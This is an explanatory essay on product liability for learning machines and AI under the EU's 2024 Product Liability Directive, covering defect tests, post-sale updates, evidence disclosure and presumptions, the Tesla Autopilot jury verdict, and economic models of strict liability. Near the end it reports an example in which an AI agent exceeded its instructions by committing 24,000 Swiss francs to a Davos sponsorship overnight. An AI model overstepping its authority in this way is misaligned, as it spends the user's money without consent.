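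Northern Ireland has less choice because the Windsor Framework, the agreement that keeps the Irish land border open after Brexit, requires it to keep following many EU rules on goods. The 1985 Directive is one of those rules, and the agreement generally treats a reference to an EU law as including whatever replaces it, so Northern Ireland must implement the 2024 Directive, as CMS reports. Once it does, someone injured by a defective navigation app in Belfast will be able to sue the developer without proving carelessness. In Liverpool, they may first have to persuade a court that the app is a product.

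## When a learning system is defective

Even if an app counts as a product, product liability requires a defect. A defect is easy to identify in a cracked brake hose, because the hose differs from the one the manufacturer meant to make. But a trained system can injure someone while working just as its developer built it, and the court must then decide how safe the system should have been.

### Expected safety and feasible alternatives

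European courts ask whether a product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect. According to the preamble to the European Union's 2024 Directive, *Liability for defective products*, this means the expectations of the public at large, not those of any particular person. Hardly anyone has a view on how often it is acceptable for a delivery robot to misjudge a kerb, so in practice judges have to decide how much safety it is reasonable to demand.

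*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) lists three kinds of defect in American law: manufacturing defects, design defects, and inadequate warnings or instructions. Copies of a program are normally identical, so disputes about trained systems mostly concern design and warnings.

In a lawsuit over Tesla's Autopilot, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida wrote in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) that Florida courts judge designs by two tests. Under the consumer expectations test, which is close to the European test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk,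 and that the product was not reasonably safe without that design. The manufacturer does not have to choose the safest possible design.

Consumers' expectations are a poor guide to whether a product is defective when the accident is unusual. In *Harcourt v. Tesla*, a two-year-old climbed into a car that the child's mother had left parked with the doors open and the key inside, and drove it into her. A California appeals court rejected the mother's claim in March 2026 because, as Axelrad (2026) explains, she had not shown that the design fell below the minimum safety that ordinary consumers commonly assume.

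The risk-utility test gives a court something more definite to examine, but it brings back part of the inquiry into the manufacturer's conduct that strict liability normally makes unnecessary. Gabison and Xian note that the test can resemble negligence, because courts assess the manufacturer's care by considering existing alternative designs.

### Why an error is not enough

A developer trains a model by adjusting it until its answers fit a large set of examples, rather than by writing a rule for every situation. The model then applies the resulting patterns to new situations and will get some of them wrong. More data or better sensors can reduce these errors but not eliminate them, and often the developer can only exchange one kind of error for another. A delivery robot that brakes at the faintest sign of a pedestrian will seldom hit one, but it will also stop for shadows and plastic bags,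 and a cyclist behind may run into it.

This makes the European test awkward to apply. If people are entitled to expect that a robot will never hit a pedestrian its cameras could see, every such collision proves a defect, and the manufacturer's liability becomes almost as strict as a car owner's. If they are entitled to expect only a good average safety record, someone injured by a bizarre mistake could lose their claim because the robot has that record.

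The risk-utility test raises a different problem, because alternative designs for a trained model are hard to assess. A claimant injured by a circular saw can describe the guard that the manufacturer left off, but the alternative to a trained model is often the same model trained on different data. Nobody can say with confidence how that version would have behaved without training it, and even if it had avoided the claimant's accident, it might have caused others.

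Identical copies also make each ruling more important. According to the Directive's preamble, a court should be able to treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This is meant for products such as life-sustaining medical devices, for which safety expectations are especially high. If a court applied the same reasoning to software, one proven defect could count against every machine running that version. That would be sensible for a dangerous flaw, but not for the ordinary errors that every trained model makes.

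### What Article 7 adds

Article 7 of the 2024 Directive keeps the test of expected safety but also treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires.

This could help the robot mower's neighbour. If the Machinery Regulation's limit on a machine's movement space covers the mower, the neighbour can argue that crossing the boundary was a defect, even if it rarely happens. But few safety rules are this definite. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be accurate but sets no general maximum error rate.

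The court must consider all the circumstances, and the European Union added several to the list with connected and learning products in mind:

- the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after the sale
- the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it
- safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity
- any recall or similar action by an authority or a company
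- for a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, any failure to do so

If a mower takes commands from a smart-home hub, its manufacturer has to consider what happens when the hub sends a wrong one. A security weakness can make a product defective, which removes the earlier doubt about whether products like a hackable car radio could count as defective. A recall is evidence of a defect but does not create a presumption of one.

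The preamble also weakens two common defences. A manufacturer cannot make a dangerous product safe just by listing its dangers, and foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator losing concentration.

A product is not defective for the sole reason that a better one exists. The 1985 Directive limited this rule to better products that appeared later, but the new text also covers updates and better products already on sale. Because the rule says "sole", a court can still treat a safer competing product as evidence of a defect, alongside other facts.

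### An invented case: three ways to judge a driving system

The figures in this example are invented. Human drivers of small delivery vehicles injure 2 people per million hours. A company sells a driving system, A, that injures 1.0, while a rival's system injures 0.4. The company then releases an update that lowers A's rate to 0.8, but 0.1 of that comes from a new kind of failure in which the system sometimes does not recognise people carrying large boxes.

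| Driver | Injuries per million hours | Injuries in 10 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 2.0 | 20 |
| System A as sold | 1.0 | 10 |
| System A after the update | 0.8 | 8, including 1 of the new kind |
| Rival system | 0.4 | 4 |

Even before the update, A causes half as many injuries as the average human driver, but that average includes drunk drivers and people looking at their phones. If they cause half the injuries in a small share of the hours, a sober, attentive driver injures only slightly more than one person per million hours, so A as sold is barely safer than that driver.

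As sold, A injures two and a half times as many people per hour as the rival, and after the update it injures twice as many. This is good evidence that a safer design was feasible, provided that the rival's technology was available in time and does the same job at a reasonable cost. But hourly rates can be misleading if the rival's vehicles are slower. If they need twice as many hours for the same deliveries, they injure 0.8 people while doing the work that A does in a million hours, which is no better than A after the update.

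The updated A injures two fewer people in every 10 million hours than the old version, but the old version would have recognised the person with the box. A court could ask whether the company could have kept the improvement without the new failure. If so, the rate would have been 0.7, and the company exposed people to an avoidable risk. If not, the realistic alternative was the old version, which injures more people, so the update would be hard to fault under the risk-utility test. A European court might still hold that people are entitled to expect a vehicle to notice somebody carrying a box.

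Scholars disagree about which comparison should count. Mark Geistfeld, an American tort scholar, favours comparison with human drivers. His *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) proposed treating an automated vehicle as reasonably safe if testing showed it to be at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. System A would only just meet that standard when sold. The Expert Group's proposal for operators compares machines with one another once they outperform people, so A would already be compared with its rival.

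Wagner, the Berlin law professor who commented on the German bill, prefers to judge a system by its overall accident record rather than judge each accident by human standards. But he has also warned that if the best algorithm set the standard, every other manufacturer's system would be defective. That would include A, even though it prevents half of the injuries that human drivers cause, and the rule would discourage newcomers with less data. Yet if A only had to be safer than human drivers, its manufacturer would have little legal reason to catch up with the rival. The human record therefore seems better suited to setting a minimum, with the rival's system as evidence of what else was possible. The person with the box also needs a court to examine the particular failure, because an overall rate can't show whether the company could have avoided it.

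### Products that change after the sale

Under the 1985 Directive, courts judged whether a product was defective as of the date it went into circulation. Under the 2024 Directive, they must also consider the date it left the manufacturer's control, if that was later. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it makes or authorises changes to the product, or is merely able to supply updates, itself or through another company.

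Suppose a mower goes on sale in 2027 and its manufacturer can still update it in 2031. A court could consider what people were entitled to expect in 2031, when other mowers might reliably detect bare feet. The existence of better mowers would not by itself make this one defective, but it might influence what the public is entitled to expect. The Directive does not say whether a manufacturer can end its control by shutting down its update servers. If it could, companies would have an incentive to stop supporting their products.

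The later-defect defence still exists, but a manufacturer cannot use it for defects due to software within its control. The preamble mentions machine-learning algorithms as well as updates, so it makes no difference to this defence whether the mower crossed the boundary because of the update or because of something it had learned. The manufacturer could still use the defence if an independent mechanic had fitted the blade badly.

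If a mower becomes dangerous because its manufacturer failed to supply a necessary security update, the manufacturer also cannot escape liability by showing that the mower was safe when sold. The Directive does not itself oblige anyone to provide updates, though the Cyber Resilience Act and other laws may.

The result is different if the manufacturer supplied the update and the household did not install it. The preamble treats installation by the owner as outside the manufacturer's control. If the mower was defective from the start, the manufacturer remains liable to the injured neighbour, because someone else's failure to act does not reduce its liability. If the danger arose only later, the manufacturer may be able to use the later-defect defence. If that defence succeeded, the neighbour would have to sue the household and prove that the household was careless in not installing the update.

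### Whether unforeseen behaviour is an undiscoverable defect

The development risk defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but the 2024 Directive is unclear about which time counts. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or" while it was within the manufacturer's control, so a manufacturer might argue that it can choose the earlier date. But one passage of the preamble mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the defect must have remained undiscoverable throughout that period. This reading also fits better with the limits on the later-defect defence.

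The difference could matter for machine vision. In 2013, researchers showed that a neural network could misidentify an image after changes too small for people to notice. A company that had sold a camera system before then might have argued that nobody could have discovered this weakness. Under the stricter reading of Article 11, a company today would lose that defence once researchers published a similar weakness, if it could still update its cameras.

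Manufacturers may make a similar argument about learned behaviour. The mower's manufacturer might say that nobody could have known this mower would learn to treat the neighbour's path as lawn. Much depends on how the court describes the defect. The particular mistake may have been unforeseeable, but it was obvious that a learning mower might leave the garden and that a fixed boundary, which its learning cannot change, could prevent this.

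The preamble supports this broader description, stating that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable" for behaviour that causes harm. However, a preamble only helps courts interpret the articles, and Article 11 has no exception for learning systems, so a court could still accept the defence for a failure of a kind previously unknown to science.

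The Expert Group wanted to drop the development-risk defence where it was predictable that unforeseen developments might occur, which would include most products that learn in use. The usual argument for the defence, that a company cannot prevent or insure against a risk nobody knows about, is weak for ordinary statistical errors. A developer that has measured one injury per million hours can estimate how many people will be injured and include the cost in its price, even if it does not know who they will be.

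Member states that already exclude the defence must notify the Commission by 9 December 2026 if they want to keep doing so. A state that wants a new exclusion for a particular kind of product must show that the exclusion is proportionate and wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. An exclusion for delivery robots could probably meet the conditions, but one for all AI might be too broad. Since Finland excludes the defence and Germany generally keeps it, a manufacturer could be liable in Finland but not in Germany for the same undiscoverable defect.

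### The Autopilot verdict

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an American jury had to decide whether a driver-assistance system was defective even though the driver had plainly been careless. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot steers the car within its lane and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. The cruise control would have held the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62.

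He then dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet, but gave no audible warning and did not brake. It hit the Chevrolet and pushed it into a couple standing nearby. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

The claimants relied partly on the car's failure to stop, although one of their experts conceded that he had never firmly concluded that the emergency brake should have activated. The claimants also argued that Autopilot's design encouraged drivers to depend on it too much and did too little to keep them alert. The manual said that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on roads like this one. In three months McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", which switched Autopilot off after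 he ignored warnings to pay attention. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that he could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, lists three features that the claimants said were missing: a limit on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane.

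The claimants also said that Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla replied that everybody knows it is dangerous to drive without looking. The judge, Beth Bloom, thought the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which might be less obvious. The name "Autopilot" could mislead people, and many consumers in Tesla's own surveys thought it meant the car could drive itself. Bloom let the jury decide both the design and warning claims.

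In August 2025 the jury found Tesla liable, assigning 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla (Washington Legal Foundation, *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla*, 2026). The total award, including McGee's share, was $329 million (Exlitem, *Jury Awards $329M in Fatal Florida Crash*, 2026). Tesla's part was about $243 million, made up of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages (Autoblog, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*). McGee had settled separately, and Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer (Fortune, 2025).

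The law firm WSHB attributes the size of the $200 million punitive award partly to evidence about Tesla's marketing. That evidence concerned the company's conduct, so the amount is a poor measure of how dangerous the design was.

A European court applying the 2024 Directive could well have found a defect too, because drivers' lapses of concentration are foreseeable and warnings alone do not make a product safe. Tesla would have had to compensate the couple in full despite McGee's carelessness, and then try to recover McGee's share. But the Directive would have given the couple no right to punitive damages, because it provides only for compensation.

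Tesla asked the court to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, arguing among other things that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries (Tesla, 2025). Bloom had held before the trial that an injury can have several legal causes. In February 2026 she refused, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026).

Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash and that the missing features were not standard in the industry. Florida law requires courts to judge a product by the scientific and technical knowledge available when the manufacturer made it. But a feature can be feasible before it is standard, and the Model S already applied a lower speed limit away from highways, which suggests that Tesla could also have restricted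 where Autopilot worked. The Chamber's argument is stronger for automatic braking, because a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may also brake for ones that do not exist and be hit from behind.

The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek. That limit would be about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

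Few juries have considered such designs, partly because Tesla has settled other cases. In September 2026 it settled a lawsuit over a fatal 2023 crash in which a car using Autopilot hit a parked fire truck (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

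## Who must prove defect and cause

The couple in the Autopilot crash had to persuade a jury that the system was defective and that the defect had contributed to their injuries. European claimants normally have to prove the same two things, as well as the damage. When a robot or a program injures someone, most of the evidence is on the manufacturer's computers. Legislators can leave the injured person to find that evidence, make the manufacturer prove that its product was safe, or adopt a rule somewhere in between.

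### Four ways to divide the burden

Manufacturers benefit most when the claimant must prove everything. Industry was largely content with this rule when the European Commission reviewed the 1985 Directive in 2018. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce later complained that the Commission's proposal for a new directive contained "ambiguous claimant-friendly presumptions". In practice, the old rule was less harsh than it sounds. In 2017 the European Court of Justice allowed French courts to infer from strong circumstantial evidence that a vaccine had caused an illness, even without conclusive scientific proof. However, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies notes that fully reversing the burden of proof would have infringed the 1985 Directive.

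Court-ordered disclosure leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but makes evidence easier to get. Almost every member state had some such rule before the 2024 Directive. Claimants in Sweden could request any document, while those in Germany and Italy had to name a specific one, which is hard without knowing what files the manufacturer keeps. France thought its judges' existing powers to order evidence and draw inferences were sufficient for AI cases.

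Under a rebuttable presumption, once the claimant proves one fact, the court treats another as established unless the defendant disproves it. The 2024 Directive combines such presumptions with disclosure. The Commission proposed a similar combination for fault-based claims but later withdrew the proposal.

Fully reversing the burden of proof is the hardest option on manufacturers, because they lose if the disputed fact remains unclear. The Expert Group came closest to supporting it. Under its proposal, victims would generally still have had to prove that a technology caused their harm. The producer would then have had to disprove the defect if it was disproportionately difficult or expensive to establish how safe the product should have been, or that it fell short of that standard.

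Once a presumption applies, the manufacturer has to disprove the presumed fact, much as it would if the burden of proof were reversed. How much the claimant has to show first matters most.

### The evidence that proof is the obstacle

About 60 per cent of the 798 claims in the European Commission's 2018 evaluation succeeded. Of the claims that failed, 32 per cent did so because the claimant had not proved the defect and 21 per cent because the claimant had not proved that the defect caused the damage. The producers' defences together accounted for 10 per cent of the failures.

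If those percentages apply to all the failed claims, about 170 claimants lost for lack of proof in 17 years, or ten a year in the whole EU. The true number is certainly higher, because the French figures leave out first-instance judgments, the databases in other countries were incomplete, and most settlements are confidential. Respondents to the Commission's consultation indicated that only about a third of disputes ended in court.

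The figures are also a poor guide to how many people deserved to win. They leave out people who did not sue because of the cost, and some claimants fail to prove a defect because there was none.

Digital products are almost absent from the data. Medicines caused the most difficulty, because patients need scientific evidence to link an illness to a drug. In the Bulgarian case about a data storage unit, the owner failed to prove damage because there was no proof that the lost files had ever been on it. No presumption in the new Directive would have supplied that proof.

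Reliable figures on the cost of proof are just as scarce. The evaluation found that court fees ranged from under €200 in countries such as Belgium to over €1,000 in Hungary and Slovakia, but it could not give a general figure for the cost of lawyers and experts. It concluded only that costs could be prohibitive for consumers, depending on the product. The Commission's later estimate of the extra cost of an AI case in Austria was for lawyers' fees, so hiring an expert to analyse the software would probably add to that cost.

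Critics of the reform thought this was too little evidence. *Consequences of the revised Product Liability Directive*, a paper from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, points out that the Commission admitted in its own impact assessment that problems of proof with new technology "have not yet appeared in national courts". The criticism is fair for AI. The 2018 figures do show that product claims most often fail on proof, and the trouble with medicines suggests that complexity makes this worse. It is reasonable to expect the same of learning machines, but this is still a prediction.

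### What the Expert Group wanted in 2019

The Expert Group observed that digital products are hard to understand but can record what they do in great detail. It wanted to require producers to build in logging wherever a record would typically be essential for finding out what happened, provided that this was proportionate to the cost, the danger and the effect on other people's rights. The case for logging was clear for automated vehicles, because road accidents are frequent and serious and a logging device adds little to the price of a car. The case was weaker for an AI doll, because the log would have to include children's conversations. In the group's view, the producer should address the risk of a stranger hacking the doll by improving its security.

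If a log was missing, or the defendant refused reasonable access to it, the group wanted courts to presume the facts that the log would have been needed to prove. In its example, two automated cars exchange signals to decide which enters a lane first, and then collide. If the owner of one car refuses to hand over its data, the court presumes that her car signalled the other to go first and then went anyway. If her car had never recorded the signals, she would still have to pay, but she could recover the money from the producer.

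The group also proposed reversing the burden of proof against anyone who had broken a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Suppose hackers enter a home network in a way typical of insecure household devices, and the victim shows that an internet-connected kettle did not meet the legal security requirements. The kettle's producer would have to prove that the hackers got in through something else. The group considered but rejected a matching presumption in favour of companies that followed the rules, partly because new threats appear faster than legislators can write rules about them.

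For accidents with several possible causes, the group suggested adding together the probabilities of those for which one party is responsible. Suppose a retailer's delivery robot injures a pedestrian and nobody can tell why. In this example, with invented figures, there is a 20 per cent chance of an original defect, a 20 per cent chance that the retailer missed an update, and a 25 per cent chance that an employee overloaded the robot. Hackers, teenagers jumping on the robot and a falling roof tile account for the other 35 per cent. No single cause reaches 50 per cent, so the pedestrian might well lose. But the causes on the retailer's side total 65 per cent, which the group would have counted as a reason to make the retailer prove that none of them caused the injury.

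A similar idea covered products that several companies design to work together. If a smart alarm failed during a burglary and the fault lay in the alarm, the home hub or the software platform, the householder could sue all three suppliers without proving which one was responsible.

The 2024 Directive contains narrower versions of the rules on missing evidence and breaches of safety law, but it has no rule for adding up possible causes. A manufacturer is responsible for components within its control, so the injured person does not have to work out which part of a single product failed. This does not help when the householder has combined separate products.

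### Article 9: getting the evidence

Article 9 of the European Union's 2024 Directive applies once the injured person has gone to court. It has three steps:

1. The claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate.
3. If the evidence is hard to follow, the court can make the defendant present it in an accessible and understandable form, provided that the cost and effort are proportionate.

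The preamble (Council of the EU, 2024) adds that a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying what it already has. This is useful in software cases, where the raw evidence may be millions of log entries. Defendants can also ask for disclosure if they show that they need evidence to answer the claim, a right that the withdrawn proposal on fault-based claims did not give them. For instance, the mower's manufacturer could ask the neighbour for a video of the accident.

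How much a claimant must show to make a claim "plausible" is uncertain. The nearest guidance comes from competition law. According to Mondaq's *CJEU clarifies the standard for accessing evidence in competition damages cases*, the European Court of Justice lets national courts insist on narrow requests and refuse "fishing expeditions", and expects claimants to rely on the evidence reasonably available to them. Someone injured by a machine may have little more than a medical report and an account of the accident, so a court that demanded technical evidence at this stage would defeat the purpose of disclosure.

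Article 9 leaves much to national law, including requests made before a lawsuit, evidence held by third parties and how precisely the claimant must describe a document. If a cloud company stores the mower's logs and the manufacturer has no access to them, the neighbour has to rely on national procedure. The Article also does not require anyone to preserve evidence.

### Article 10: the presumptions

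Article 10 keeps the burden of proof on the claimant, and national law still sets the standard of proof. But the article lists five situations in which a court must presume the defect, the causal link or both.

| What has to happen first | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires | Defect |
| The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the risk of the damage suffered | Defect |
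| The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | Defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the defect, the link or both, but shows that what they cannot prove is likely | Defect, link or both |

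Nothing in the table relieves the claimant of proving the damage.

The presumption about safety rules also gives manufacturers an incentive to keep logs. According to the Council of the EU's text, it applies to a product that lacks the logging equipment required by law. This is a slightly odd fit, because logging does not itself prevent injuries, but the presumption ensures that a manufacturer cannot benefit from leaving the equipment out. If no law requires logging, the lack of it does not trigger the presumption.

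The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. Courts have long reasoned this way about negligence. In an 1863 English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who did not have to prove carelessness because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses.

Courts are meant to decide which damage is typical of a defect mainly by looking at similar cases. Such cases exist for brakes, but there may be none for the first accident with a new kind of robot. The claimant would then need the last presumption, in Article 10(4), which legislators wrote partly with machine learning in mind. The claimant must argue that proof is excessively difficult but need not prove that it is. In an AI case, this means the claimant need not explain how the system works or why that makes the cause hard to establish. The court considers how complex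 the product, technology, data and causal link are.

The defendant can contest all of this, including whether the difficulties are excessive, and can rebut any presumption. The Directive does not say how strong the rebuttal must be.

### The robot mower, with and without its logs

Suppose the household bought its mower in 2027, so the new Directive applies. The neighbour whose foot it cut has a good chance of winning without any logs. Crossing into the next garden may count as an obvious malfunction, and may also have broken the Machinery Regulation's limit on the mower's movement space. But the manufacturer could reply that the mower correctly followed its map, and that the household might have drawn the map wrongly. Assume the court wants to know more.

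Suppose first that the manufacturer discloses the logs. The neighbour describes the accident, provides a medical report and points out that the mower had received an update a week earlier. The court finds the claim plausible and orders the manufacturer to hand over the mower's decision log, its maps from before and after the update, and the update's test results. If these show that the update moved the stored boundary two metres into the next garden, an expert can prove the defect in the ordinary way. The court can presume the causal link, because a cut foot next door is typical of this defect. The manufacturer cannot argue in defence that the mower was safe when sold, since the defect came from software within the manufacturer's control.

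The same logs could also defeat the claim. If they show that the household drew the boundary across the neighbour's path, the manufacturer has good evidence that the mower followed its settings correctly. The neighbour would then have to argue that a safe mower stops for a foot wherever the boundary is drawn, or sue the household for carelessness.

If the manufacturer withholds the logs despite the court's order, the court must presume that the mower was defective. But the Directive does not specify what kind of defect to presume, and the refusal creates no presumption about the cause. For the causal link, the injury must still be typical of "the defect in question". It would be sensible for the court to presume the defect that the neighbour alleged, that the mower could not keep to its boundary, because the injury is then easy to link to it. A court that presumed only an unspecified defect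 would have nothing to compare the injury with. This problem would not arise under the Expert Group's version, in which the court would presume whatever the missing log was needed to prove, including the cause.

The manufacturer could still rebut the presumption, for example with a witness who saw a child carry the mower next door. But it would struggle to prove anything about the software without the records it had refused to produce. Withholding them therefore makes sense only if they are very damaging or contain secrets worth more than the claim.

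The neighbour has a weaker case if the manufacturer has deleted the logs, as the Machinery Regulation allows after a year. Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a court probably could not hold a lawful deletion against the manufacturer. The neighbour could still argue that the missing logs made proof excessively difficult, but would also have to show that a defect was likely.

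### An expert who is 55 per cent sure

Suppose the manufacturer discloses everything, but the logs are ambiguous. An independent expert sees a 55 per cent chance that a software defect sent the mower across the boundary and a 45 per cent chance that the household had set it up wrongly. The injury cost the neighbour €20,000.

The table compares three ways of deciding the claim. The last column shows how each rule would divide the total cost if there were 100 identical cases.

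| Rule | Result for the neighbour | What the manufacturer pays in 100 such cases |
|---|---|---|
| The court requires near certainty | Loses | Nothing, although its software caused about 55 of the injuries |
| The court requires more than half | Wins €20,000 | €2 million, of which about €900,000 is for injuries it did not cause |
| Article 10(4), if the court accepts that proof is excessively difficult and the manufacturer cannot rebut the presumption | Wins €20,000 | The same €2 million |

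A standard of proof that requires near certainty produces the wrong result in about 55 cases out of 100, and one that requires a probability above 50 per cent does so in about 45. The newer proportional approaches would make the manufacturer pay 55 per cent of each loss. Its total bill would then be the correct €1.1 million, but every deserving neighbour would receive too little.

Article 10(4) makes the biggest difference in countries with a high standard of proof. Such a standard would undermine the right to compensation in complex cases, according to the Council of the EU's text. In Ireland, where courts already require only a probability above 50 per cent, the rule may add little. It would help an Irish claimant only if "likely" could mean less than 50 per cent, and neither the Article nor the preamble makes clear whether it can.

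A high standard of proof could even disadvantage the manufacturer. If a court has presumed a defect and requires near certainty to disprove it, the manufacturer would fail, because the expert's figures give only a 45 per cent chance that its software was sound. A more lenient court might drop the presumption once the manufacturer had proved a genuine possibility that the household was to blame. The Expert Group describes both approaches in national law, so identical evidence could still produce different results in two member states.

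The expert's 55 per cent covered the defect and the cause together. The expert might instead have put the chance of a defect at 55 per cent, and the chance that such a defect, if present, caused the accident at 80 per cent. The chance that a defect caused the injury would then be 0.55 × 0.8, or 44 per cent. But each fact is likely on its own, and Article 10(4) lets a court presume both, so the neighbour could win even though a defect probably did not cause the injury. This can happen in any court that considers each fact separately, but the presumption makes it easier.

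### Vague thresholds and trade secrets

The complaint that the presumptions are ambiguous has some force, since "plausible", "obvious", "excessive" and "likely" can each decide a case and the Directive does not define them. Companies will find it hard to predict their liability until courts have decided a number of disputes, and the first parties to litigate will bear most of the cost of clarifying these terms. Member states must publish the final judgments of their higher courts, and the Commission must collect them in a public database, which should gradually make outcomes more predictable. Replacing the terms with fixed percentages would not help much, because experts can rarely calculate the probability of a software defect as neatly as in the example above.

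Manufacturers also fear for their trade secrets, since the evidence may reveal source code or how they trained a model. The Directive lets a court restrict who sees the documents and who attends the hearing, or allow access only to redacted versions. Competitors are less likely to sue just to see a rival's technology than they would have been under the withdrawn proposal, because only natural persons can claim for their own damage. An insurer that has paid the victim can also bring the claim, but it seldom competes with the manufacturer. However, a court could protect too much, for example by redacting the code that controls the mower's boundary, so that the neighbour's expert can't check it for a defect.

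### Weak claims and nuisance settlements

Easier proof might encourage people to bring weak claims in the hope that the manufacturer will settle. Suppose a claim for €20,000 has a 10 per cent chance of success, but disclosure and experts would cost the manufacturer an unrecoverable €15,000. The manufacturer would then spend less by settling for €8,000 than by winning in court. The risk is greater for a small manufacturer that cannot spread its legal costs over many cases. A large one may prefer to fight, because thousands of other customers have the same software and might bring claims too if it settled.

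Claimants must make their claim plausible before they can get any documents, and in much of Europe the losing side pays at least part of the winner's costs. Claimants' lawyers writing in New Law Journal (2022) expected that people suing under the reformed rules would still need to accept risk and find outside funding, which may be hard to get in some member states.

There is little data to measure the problem. ECIPE's *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU* cites the Commission's rough estimate that the reform would raise companies' liability insurance premiums by an average of 25 per cent. But that figure combines the effects of easier proof with those of including stand-alone software and new types of damage. Premiums would also rise if all the additional claims were justified, so the estimate cannot show how many would be weak.

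### When the logs do not reveal the cause

In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) argues that courts should rely mainly on logs of what an AI agent and its user did. Yao thinks research into the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet provide strong enough evidence for a liability case. In one of Yao's examples, a user asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and overnight it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. A log of its messages would show where it went beyond its instructions, without anyone having to explain what happened inside the model.

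This works less well for a machine that acts on camera images. The mower's log might record that the software classified the neighbour's path as lawn, but not why. The neighbour often will not need to know why. The motorcyclist whose brakes seized won without identifying a specific fault, and a court could likewise find that a mower that mistakes paths for lawn is not as safe as people are entitled to expect.

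The reason does matter if it determines who is responsible. The manufacturer is responsible for a poorly trained model, but may not be for a camera lens that the household never cleaned. If the log includes the camera images, an expert could run them through the versions of the software from before and after the update. If only the newer version crosses the boundary, the update is the likely cause. If both cross it, the cause is more likely to be the lens or the original design. But the Machinery Regulation requires a record of the software's decisions, which may not include the images behind them. Keeping those images would mean storing film of the neighbour's garden, which raises the kind of privacy problem that led the Expert Group to advise against logging in the doll.

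## Whether strict or fault-based liability works better

Strict liability is usually better for people who have already been hurt, because they have to prove only that a machine injured them, not that the manufacturer was careless. But the choice of rule also affects how many people get hurt, since companies base their safety spending partly on what accidents will cost them.

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two rules with an economic model. In the model, the better rule is the one that leaves the most benefit from an activity after subtracting accident losses and the cost of preventing accidents. Shavell deliberately left out legal costs and the question of who should fairly bear a loss.

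In this model, strict liability means that a company pays for every accident its product causes, whether or not the product was defective.

### What a manufacturer spends on safety

The figures in this example are invented. A company makes a garden machine that sometimes injures people next door, and each accident costs the neighbour €10,000. The company can choose among three levels of care.

| Spending on care per machine | Risk of an accident | Expected harm | Care plus expected harm |
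|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | €300 | €300 |
| €100 | 1% | €100 | €200 |
| €180 | 0.5% | €50 | €230 |

Expected harm is the risk multiplied by €10,000. The first €100 spent on care is worthwhile because it prevents €200 of expected harm, but the next €80 is not, because it prevents only €50.

Under strict liability, the company pays the full amount in the last column, so it spends €100 on care, the cheapest option. Under negligence, suppose the courts require €100 of care. A company that spends €100 then owes nothing after an accident. Spending nothing would cost it €300 in compensation, and spending €180 would give it no further protection, so it spends €100 under this rule too.

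The neighbours are equally safe under either rule. The remaining €100 of expected harm falls on them under negligence and on the company under strict liability.

### How many machines it sells

Strict liability raises the machine's price. When manufacturers compete, the price under negligence covers the cost of production and €100 of care. Under strict liability, it must also cover €100 of expected compensation.

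Suppose a customer values the machine at €150 more than it costs to produce. Under negligence, the customer buys it and gains €50, but the neighbours bear €100 of expected harm, for a net loss of €50. Under strict liability, the price is €200 above the production cost, so the customer does not buy it. This is better because the machine's full cost, including care and accidents, exceeds its value.

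Shavell illustrates this with taxis. If careful taxi drivers do not have to pay for the accidents that still happen, fares are too low, people take too many rides, and more pedestrians get hurt. A company that runs delivery robots carefully would likewise have no legal reason to run them for fewer hours. A court could in principle ask whether each journey was worth the risk, but it would rarely have the information to decide.

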